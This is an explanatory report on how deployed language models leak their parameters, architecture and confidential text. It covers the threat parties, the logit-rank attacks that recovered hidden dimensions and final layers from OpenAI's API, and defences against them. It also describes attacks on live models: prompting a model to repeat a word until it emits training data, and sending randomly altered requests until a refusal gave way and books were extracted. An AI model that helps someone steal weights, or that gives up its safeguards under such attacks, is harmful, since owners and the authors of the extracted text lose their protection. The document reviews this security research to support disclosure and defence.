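# Keeping a Deployed AI Model's Parameters and Architecture Secret

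## What a deployed model can leak, and who is placed to see it

A deployed language model is a program that takes in text and returns text to people who did not build it. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers learned in training, and a current system has billions of them. Its architecture is the structure that combines those numbers with an input, including how many layers there are, how large they are and how they connect. Running the trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. Many commercial developers keep the parameters and architecture secret and sell inference through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. But to earn money from the model, they have to run it, often on another company's machines, and every answer depends on the parameters they want to hide.

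### One request, step by step

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so its dimensions can serve as an example. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters for the model.

The program splits the text of a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088, and looks up a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. gpt-oss-120b has 128 alternative feed-forward networks ("experts") in every layer and uses four of them for each token, so it uses only about 5.1 billion of its parameters per token.

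What comes out of the last layer, at the last position in the text, is the hidden vector. Its length, 2,880 here, is the hidden dimension. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the final step in a form equivalent to this:

p = softmax(W · g(x))

Here x is the text so far, g(x) is the hidden vector of length h, and W is a matrix with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by g(x) gives l raw scores, called logits, one for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logit zᵢ into the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which makes every value positive and the total equal to one. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

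For gpt-oss-120b, the matrix W has 201,088 × 2,880 entries, or about 579 million numbers. That is half of one percent of the model, so someone who steals the last layer gets only a small part of it. W computes all 201,088 logits from only 2,880 numbers, so the logits cannot vary independently of one another.

The server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) describes storing these results on disk when it serves its V4 models, so that later requests with the same opening can reuse them. Data derived from a customer's text can therefore remain in storage after the request has finished.

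The weights sit in up to three places. One copy is stored on disk, where the owner can keep it encrypted. When the service starts, the server reads the weights into its main memory and sends them over an internal connection, the PCIe bus, to the memory of the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that the accelerator reads the weights on every pass but never changes them, so an unencrypted copy stays in its memory for as long as the service runs. In training, by contrast, the weights change constantly and rarely leave a few closely managed clusters. Serving software also lays the weights out in long contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Someone who captures the raw bytes can use that regularity to work out where the layers begin and what shape they have, even without a map of the memory.

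### Four losses

Theft of the exact parameters harms an owner most. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, but the finished file is 60.8 GiB and fits on a single accelerator with 80 GB of memory. Anyone with such a file can run the model, retrain it or sell access to it at negligible cost, and the owner cannot take it back. OpenAI acknowledged similar risks in releasing its own model: determined attackers could retrain it to bypass its refusals, and the company could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. OpenAI tested for that before publishing, whereas a thief would be taking a model whose owner had decided against publication. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model with billions of them by reverse engineering, so a total loss is far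 more likely to come from someone copying the file or the contents of memory than from someone querying the model.

A model's architecture takes far less information to describe than its parameters. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes each open model in its experiments in one row of a table, which gives the number of layers, hidden dimension, feed-forward width, vocabulary size, number of experts in total and in use, and whether the model shares one matrix between its input and its output. Nobody could run a model from that row alone, but owners still withhold it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives two reasons, competition and safety, which Carlini and colleagues quote. Knowing a system's design does make it easier to attack. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that OpenAI has published no parameter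 counts for GPT-4 or the successors it discusses, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) derives lower bounds on the size of 21 closed models from the popular text they have memorised. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters, a figure that only its developer, Anthropic, could confirm.

A rival may not need any of these numbers. It can make a working copy of the model's behaviour by training a second model on the first one's answers, which is called distillation. Carlini and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish high-fidelity copies, which give the same output as the original on every input, from high-accuracy copies, which only have to perform as well on some set of tasks. A high-accuracy copy is enough to take customers away, and keeping the parameters and architecture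 secret does least to prevent this loss because the copyist works from the answers the owner sells.

A deployed model can also leak confidential text, which often belongs to someone other than the provider. It can reproduce passages that it memorised in training, including personal details of people who have never used the service. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data used to adapt a finished model to one customer is at greater risk than the original training corpus, because there is little of it and it contains many duplicates. The system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer usually puts before each user's question, can leak too. The same paper reports that developers increasingly treat these instructions as intellectual property. Other confidential text includes the reasoning trace, which many recent models write before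 the answer and which providers often bill for but do not show, and other customers' prompts in the server's caches.

### The three parties and the five observers

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties to inference. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to keep its weights and architecture confidential. The data owner, usually the end user, wants the same for inputs and outputs. The service provider, a cloud company or whoever else runs the hardware, wants to host the work while assuring both owners that it can read neither the model nor the data. Each owner wants this confidentiality without having to trust the other two parties.

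Inference normally requires unencrypted values, so whatever does the computing has full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. Calculating on encrypted numbers would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not consider it mature enough in 2025 for inference at scale. Their design instead relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or a virtual machine whose memory the host's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

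One party can hold more than one of these roles, which changes who threatens the model's secrecy. A bank that runs a licensed model in its own server room is both data owner and service provider, so the model owner has to protect the model from a customer who controls the machine. A developer that runs its model in its own data centre has no outside provider, so its concern is intruders and staff.

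A model's owner has to consider five kinds of observer. Users have the least access. They see only the model's answers, its response times and, if the API offers them, the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The provider decides how much of this to return, so it can use the interface as a defence.

Another tenant of the same hardware can learn from response times, though it never receives anyone else's answers. Zhou and colleagues describe how one tenant's requests can change how long another's take, because a serving system handles several customers' requests together and reuses stored results for prompts that begin alike. This timing can reveal text and sometimes a feature of the architecture. Zhou and colleagues put a network eavesdropper in the same class, since the sizes of encrypted packets also carry information. Jain and colleagues add the more serious possibility that a neighbouring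 virtual machine or GPU reaches the accelerator's memory over a poorly separated network or interconnect, which would expose the weights.

The operator of the host administers the operating system, the storage and the layer that divides the machine among its tenants. Unless special hardware prevents it, the operator can read everything in memory. Encrypting the stored copy of the model helps only if the operator cannot get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud company, changes the rule on who may request decryption, and decrypts the weights.

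Someone with physical possession of the machine can bypass the software, for instance by attaching a recording device to the PCIe bus or a probe to the accelerator. An intruder or insider on the inference server has the same access as the serving program, and can read the unencrypted weights and every request as it arrives. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the memory layout to defend against outside observers, but this does not stop an attacker on the server, whom they explicitly exclude. The remaining defence is to make the weights hard to copy off the server. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each, so a cap on outgoing traffic (an egress limit) can make copying them take a long time.

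| Observer | Losses within reach | Defence meant for it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Working copy of the behaviour; confidential text; architecture; a small part of the parameters | Narrower interface; monitoring of queries |
| Another tenant | Confidential text; architecture; parameters if memory isolation fails | Separate caches; isolated memory and networks; scrambled memory layout |
| Operator of the host | All four | TEE with attestation (a signed statement of which software is running); computing on encrypted data |
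| Holder of the physical machine | All four | TEE with protection against physical attack; disguised weights on customers' devices |
| Intruder or insider on the inference server | All four | Restricted facilities; few people with access; egress limits |

The order is approximate. Someone probing the bus may understand less of the data crossing it than an operator with a password would, and one person can hold several positions. For example, an operator can also buy an account and query the model.

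### How far each kind of evidence reaches

Carlini and colleagues prove that the logits from enough prompts reveal a model's hidden dimension, h, provided that the hidden vectors and the matrix W both use all h dimensions. When they tried the method on GPT-2 Small, an old open model with a hidden dimension of 768, it returned 757. The calculation was correct, but the proof's condition did not hold, because the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions. The researchers also assume that an attacker learns nothing from timing, which is reasonable for a study of what answers reveal but unrealistic for a shared server.

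Tests on live services show that an attack works in practice, but their results go out of date. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after hearing from Carlini and colleagues, so the result now describes interfaces that no longer exist in that form. In laboratory tests, researchers choose the hardware, often know the model in advance and can keep other work off the machine. An attacker in a busy data centre has none of these advantages, so an attack that works in the laboratory may fail there or take far longer.

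Among the papers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 15 of 50 defences (30%) included a service in commercial use, compared with 45 of 70 attack and measurement studies (64.3%). They caution that these shares describe their own selection of papers. They also found that existing benchmarks test almost exclusively whether a model keeps to its rules under attack, and that no public benchmark covers leaks through timing and other side effects of inference. They add that testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks makes it look stronger than it is.

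Company reports are often the only source on what attackers attempt in practice. But the company often has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the company holds the logs. Zhao and colleagues mention allegations that some AI developers built their models by copying competitors' models, and note that specific claims are still disputed. Expert threat models rank attackers up to the most capable states, but little is public about those states' methods, so the rankings rely more on judgement than on observed cases.

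Defences also need to be studied together, because a real service combines several and one can undermine another's guarantee. For example, response times from a shared cache can reveal information that the rest of the system keeps confidential. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and found none that tested these combinations, such as whether a TEE still keeps customers' prompts separate when the server inside it reuses stored results across customers.

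## Proofs and live tests of recovering parameters from a model's answers

Users who see a model's probabilities as well as its text can calculate part of the model using only linear algebra. Two groups of researchers did this with OpenAI's commercial service in early 2024.

### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

Suppose that a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Its final matrix W then has four rows and two columns. Let the rows be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If a prompt produces the hidden vector (a, b), the four logits are a, b, a + b and a − b. Three prompts might give these results:

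| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (0, 5) | (0, 5, 5, −5) |

A user who sees only the last column can still work out that C's logits are twice B's minus A's. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A's and B's logits, because two numbers determine all four scores. The rank of a set of vectors is the largest number of them that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is two, which is the hidden dimension.

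The same holds at any size. If H is a matrix with one hidden vector in each column, the matrix of logits is Q = W · H. H has only h rows, so the rank of Q cannot exceed h, however many prompts the user sends. With more than h varied prompts, the rank normally equals h, though there are exceptions such as GPT-2 Small.

Computers round their results, so no logit vector is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, which lists how far the data extend in each independent direction. The values are large for real directions and tiny for those created by rounding, so the number of values before the sudden drop gives the hidden dimension, h. For Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For LLaMA 65B it came at 8,192, the model's exact hidden dimension. The user needs scores for only slightly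 more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

Commercial interfaces usually return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, instead of logits. This protects very little, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in that answer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, remove this constant by subtracting the average log-probability from each value. They prove that the probabilities are confined to as few dimensions as the logits, and call the space of possible outputs the model's image.

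### What the answers leave undetermined

Finding W itself is harder, because different matrices can give identical answers. For any invertible h × h matrix S, replacing W with W · S and every hidden vector v with S⁻¹ · v leaves the logits the same, because the two changes cancel out.

In the toy model, let S have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The rows of W become (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), and prompt A's hidden vector changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1). The logits are still (2, 1, 3, 1). An attacker could not tell the two versions apart with any number of queries.

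That argument assumes that the rest of the model could produce the altered hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues prove that it could by constructing, for any transformer of the usual kind, a second set of parameters with a different W and the same outputs. In models that normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step, as most do, their construction works only for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

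Normalisation also helps an attacker because it puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) restates how fitting that ellipsoid narrows the uncertainty from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one. But the fit's computing time can grow with the sixth power of h, and Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

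The undetermined matrix S is small compared with W. For gpt-oss-120b, S would have 2,880 × 2,880 entries, or 8.3 million, against 579 million in W. An orthogonal matrix of that size has about half as many free parameters. Compressed weights might remove even this uncertainty. Providers often store each weight in only four or eight bits, and only the true matrix among the candidates should consist entirely of permitted values. Carlini and colleagues raise this possibility but note that finding that matrix is computationally intractable in general, though perhaps not for every model.

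The uncertainty disappears when the rest of the model is public. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied this case in *Grey-box extraction of natural language models* (2021). As Carlini and colleagues summarise it, the target combines a public, pretrained body with a private final layer. An attacker can run the public part to get the hidden vectors and then solve for W directly. In the toy model, prompts A and B give the equations 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 for the first row (w₁, w₂) of W. The only solution is (1, 0), the true row.

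A company that takes an open model and trains only a new last layer is therefore vulnerable to this attack if it sells access to the scores. If it also retrains the layers below, the attacker's hidden vectors no longer match the real ones, and solving the equations gives the wrong parameters.

### Exact extraction of small ReLU networks

Older research does recover whole networks, but much simpler ones. Each neuron in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes u, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs u if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore changes along straight lines as the input changes, with a bend wherever some neuron's u crosses zero.

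Suppose a neuron outputs 3 · max(0, 2x − 4). Its output is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker can find this bend and measure the change in slope by querying points close together. If the neuron has several inputs, the changes in slope along different directions reveal the ratios between its weights. The attacker can't distinguish this neuron from 6 · max(0, x − 2) because both compute the same function, so either one works in a copy of the model.

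The sign, which determines the side of the bend where the neuron is active, is harder to recover. Since max(0, u) = u + max(0, −u), neurons active on opposite sides produce the same bend, and their outputs differ only by the linear term u, which other parts of the network could supply. The attacker has to determine the signs in one layer before moving on to the next.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented an attack of this kind at the CRYPTO conference in 2020. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the number of queries it needed grew polynomially with the size of the network, but guessing the neurons' signs took exponential time. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found a way to determine the signs in polynomial time.

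These attacks needed the network's numerical outputs. Later methods used only the final label, such as "dog" or "car". Chen and colleagues published an exponential-time method in 2024, and Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published one in 2025 that they described as polynomial-time. The 2025 method uses the boundary in input space where the label changes, since the shape of that boundary also depends on the neurons.

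Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that description. An attacker is unlikely to find the bend produced by a neuron that is almost always active, and a single such neuron can stop the attack. Catching the neuron as it switches off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks, so Ito and colleagues propose recovering its effect from later layers instead. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to recover every neuron's sign exactly from labels alone in polynomial time, but finding a neuron that hardly ever switches is a separate step from finding its sign.

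Other work from 2026 relaxes further assumptions. At CRYPTO 2026, Asselineau and colleagues presented an attack on networks with activations other than ReLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need for the attacker to know the network's structure beforehand, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

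None of these attacks can yet recover a whole language model. Carlini and colleagues explain why the attacks available in 2024 did not work on language models. A language model takes tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount to measure the slope of the output. It also contains attention and normalisation, which the attacks can't handle, and its interface returns numbers with limited precision. Language models are also far larger than the typical target of this research, which the paper describes as a three-layer network with 100 neurons. Later papers have made the attacks on simple networks more general but have not extended them to whole language models.

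### The live tests of 2024

The ReLU attacks start at the input and work upwards, but Carlini and colleagues started at the output, where a transformer's last step is a plain matrix multiplication. They had noticed the low-rank argument in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that commercial interfaces exposed enough information to apply it.

Logit bias made the attack possible. It is a number that a customer can add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax, which lets developers ban or favour particular words. OpenAI's interface accepted values from −100 to 100 for up to 300 tokens and also returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. A large bias could therefore lift four unlikely tokens into the top five, next to the token that would otherwise have come first. Within one answer, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference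 between the two biased logits, because the softmax constant cancels. Subtracting the known bias gives the difference between the original logits. The researchers repeated this across the vocabulary to assemble a complete set of logits for one prompt, then did the same for other prompts.

OpenAI gave them permission to test five models that were available on 1 January 2024. The results were as follows:

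| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not run) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use. For ada and babbage, the researchers compared the recovered matrix with the real one after applying the h × h matrix that best aligned the two. The typical error per entry was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, in their tests on open models, randomly initialised weights differed from the real ones by about 0.02.

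The paper says the full attack worked on all five models, but its results table marks the attack as not implemented on three of them, to protect their weights. The evidence for recovering a whole layer from a live service therefore comes from two old models that OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI had also consented to the tests, so they don't show whether its monitoring would have stopped someone without permission from sending the millions of queries involved.

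The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023 and waited the usual 90 days. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers then published their paper, after deleting the data they had taken from OpenAI's models.

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently. They first checked their method on open Pythia models with hidden dimensions between 512 and 1,024, and the drop appeared exactly at each model's hidden dimension. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The service sometimes returned slightly different probabilities for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They told the apparent copies apart by the gap between the two highest log-probabilities, which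 does not change when the bias applies only to other tokens.

For gpt-3.5-turbo, the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues still guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured rank. This explanation is plausible, but it would require about 500 of their 6,000 outputs to be faulty. The measurement alone supports only an upper limit of about 4,650, and OpenAI has not published the true value.

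They also suggested that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models of that width do. They allowed that the total could be much higher if the model was divided into experts. gpt-oss-120b, for example, is narrower but has well over 100 billion parameters.

Neither group recovered anything below the final layer, and nobody has publicly shown that this is possible from a commercial language model's answers. Earlier layers are harder to recover because their outputs pass through non-linear steps, after which the rank may no longer match the number of hidden numbers. Suppose a single hidden number t produces the pair (t, −t). All such pairs lie on one line, so their rank is one. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so t = 2 gives (2, 0) and t = −3 gives (0, 3). These two pairs are independent, so the rank is two even though there is still only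 one hidden number. Carlini and colleagues write that a single non-linear step breaks their attack, and they doubt that any direct extension could recover a whole model.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

The two groups disagreed about whether providers should close the leak. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing a model's hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor build a better model, while access to the model's image helps customers check what they are paying for. If the probabilities change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes too, the provider has updated the last layer. The same test can expose a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical harm from an attacker recovering the last layer, but they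 worried about what later attacks might reveal and proposed ways to prevent the leak.

**Withholding log-probabilities** removes a measure of how confident the model is in each word, but does not stop the attack while logit bias remains available. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model chooses it, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. Carlini and colleagues did this with 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. They also calculated that, under simplified assumptions, any attack of similar precision would need at least about three queries per logit, because a reply that names one token carries limited information.

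The higher price may not deter attackers for long. Finlayson and colleagues point out that once someone has mapped a model's image, each new set of probabilities requires only about as many measurements as the model has hidden dimensions, because the remaining probabilities can be calculated. One person could pay for the mapping and publish it for everyone else.

Removing the logit bias setting blocks both 2024 attacks, but developers lose a way to restrict answers to a permitted set of tokens or steer a model without retraining it. Partial restrictions are weaker than they look. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that showed only the top token's log-probability and allowed a bias of either 0 or −1. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 makes the top token very slightly more probable, and the size of the change reveals the unlikely token's probability.

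They proposed replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of its legitimate uses. But by the same arithmetic, a ban would still reveal the banned token's probability if the provider calculated the displayed values after applying the ban. Another option is to let customers use logit bias or see log-probabilities, but never both in the same request. This keeps both features for most purposes and makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

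Even without logit bias, a single log-probability per answer can reveal information about a model's hidden dimension. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* introduces NightVision, which uses strange prompts to make a model choose among a wide range of tokens. It samples each prompt up to a million times, keeps the tokens that appear under most of the prompts, and looks for a drop in the resulting table. In tests on 32 open models, its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. Four were exact and twelve were within 10%, but the worst were off by 49% to 64%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sampling budget ran out before the true drop appeared.

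NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, an approximate width would cost about $400,000. The researchers didn't try it on a commercial service. NightVision recovers none of W, so removing logit bias still protects the parameters.

Rounding a model's weights does not stop an attacker from recovering its hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues compressed Llama-7B to eight and then four bits per weight and recovered the same dimension with the same number of queries. The rank argument still applies because a rounded W still has h columns. Rounding the displayed scores happens after the multiplication, so it can break the linear relationships between them. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, but scores of 1.4, 1.4 and 2.8 round to 1, 1 and 3.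 Coarse rounding therefore blurs the drop that an attacker looks for, but it also makes the scores less useful to developers who need to compare tokens with similar probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues simulated adding random noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage, and found that more noise made the recovered matrix less accurate. The noise has to be the same each time a user repeats a prompt, or the user can average it away. It also makes the probabilities less useful to legitimate users. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a defence that borrows from watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later. The defence shifts the logits to spoil the estimate of their rank, and its practical value depends on how well the model still writes.

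**Changing the last layer.** A provider could defeat the rank argument by inserting a non-linear step between two final matrices. This works only if the intermediate vector is longer than the vocabulary, so the second matrix would need more entries than the square of the vocabulary size. For gpt-oss-120b, that is over 40 billion entries, about a third of the model's current size. Finlayson and colleagues mention other architectures without this bottleneck, but a provider would have to train a new model to use them.

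Disguising an existing model is easier. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last matrix of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers, which made the model appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. The additions must be large enough to look real but small enough to leave the answers almost unchanged.

**Limits and monitoring.** A provider could also cap the number of biased queries for each prompt. An attacker with several accounts could get around a cap on each customer, so the provider would have to keep a shared record of all customers' prompts, which would reduce their privacy. The provider could instead monitor for suspicious patterns of queries, but Carlini and colleagues note that earlier detectors of this kind were often easy to evade.

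### What OpenAI and Google changed, and what they expose in late 2026

Both companies limited requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI changed its API so that the bias no longer affected the log-probabilities shown to the customer. This made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the 2024 attack did not work on its models.

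*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a study of recovering hidden prompts, describes OpenAI's interface as still offering both logit bias and the top token's log-probability. The researchers combine the two by searching for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token, the slower method that the 2024 changes left possible.

In late 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference still lists a logit bias from −100 to 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, with a warning that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Gemini's interface exposes the top 20 scores, as do several OpenAI models. By contrast, the NightVision paper reports that most providers show only the chosen token's score and no longer allow logit bias.

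Part of the disagreement may come from differences between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported getting log-probabilities for several alternative tokens from GPT-5.1. From GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the same user could get only the chosen token's log-probability, and requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error. Another user later reported getting 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from its smaller version. These are customers' own tests, and a server error could be a fault as easily as a deliberate restriction.

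Reasoning models seem to expose less. Users in the same thread quote an error message from the original GPT-5 models stating that log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models. In another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. NightVision relies on one of these settings, temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

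Some models let customers switch reasoning off, and some of the successful requests in the first thread did so. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, customers can do this with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI still withholds log-probabilities whenever a model reasons, users of GPT-6 Astra see only its text and response times, and neither the 2024 attacks nor NightVision's estimate of the hidden dimension would work on it.

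## Live tests of confidential text in model outputs

Hiding a model's probabilities does not keep confidential text out of its answers. The model may have memorised the text in training, the operator may have written it into the system prompt, or the application may have added it to the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. Retrieved documents, stored conversations and database results enter the context this way. An operator can change the prompt or the context between requests, but memorised text stays in the weights until someone retrains the model.

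### Confirming a match when the training set is secret

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues call a training passage extractable if someone without access to the training set can write a prompt that makes the model output it verbatim. With a commercial model, the tester also has to show that the passage was in the training set and that the model didn't produce the same words by chance.

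To avoid counting chance matches, the researchers required a match to be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. This was double the 25-token limit they had seen in news articles written after the training data was collected, which shared no longer run with that data apart from quotations. Because the training set was secret, they compared outputs with nine terabytes of public text, merged from four collections that developers use for training. If a model outputs a run of 50 tokens that also appears in this text, memorisation is by far the most likely explanation.

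When the researchers sent ordinary prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, only 0.02% of its output tokens fell in such matches, compared with 0.85% for a presumably similar OpenAI model without the chat training. But when asked to repeat one word endlessly, gpt-3.5-turbo drifted out of its chat behaviour and emitted training text about 150 times as often. This showed that chat training had suppressed the memorised text without removing it. For $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with personal details. The attack didn't work on the other production models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

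### Whole books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models on much longer passages in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the continuation was close to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until the model complied.

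Their measure, near-verbatim recall, tolerates small slips. It finds runs of identical words in the right order, joins runs separated by only a few words, and discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. For example, a 60-word match and a 50-word match with one wrong word between them count as 110 words, though neither would count alone. The total is then divided by the length of the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

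| Model | Attempts to get past the refusal | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The rows are not a ranking of the models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported its best run. They mainly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models could continue its opening.

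GPT-4.1's score was low (4.0%) partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. It sometimes accepted an identical request later, so the score is a poor measure of how much of the book its weights contain.

### A disputed test using fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used this service to train GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand plot summaries into full prose. They also trained the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 to do this. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 answers to each. They report recovering up to 85–90% of a book, including single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make the models reproduce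 text by more than 30 other authors.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also worked on the two studies above, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the coverage figures for two main reasons. The coverage measure counts any run of five matching words, which a fluent writer could produce by chance, and the summaries were made from the book itself, so they supply names, events and some of the original wording. Liu and colleagues remove five-word runs that also appear in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from scattered words in the summary. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, measured coverage was 20–51% even though no answer contained more than 20 consecutive matching words from the passage the model was asked to expand.

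In the current version of the study, when models were tested on other books by the author used for fine-tuning, 89.8% of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and only 1.7% in runs of 50 or more. *Coraline* is an exception, since runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book in GPT-4o's answers. When Liu and colleagues scored books against answers written for unrelated books, average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% and 48.5% in their two main experiments. That control measures chance overlap, but it can't detect help from the summary, because the summary described a different book. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained would test both objections.

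The long passages are enough to show that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it normally does not output. But the missing control is needed to support the claim that a model will reproduce nearly all of a typical book.

### Why a strict count is a lower bound

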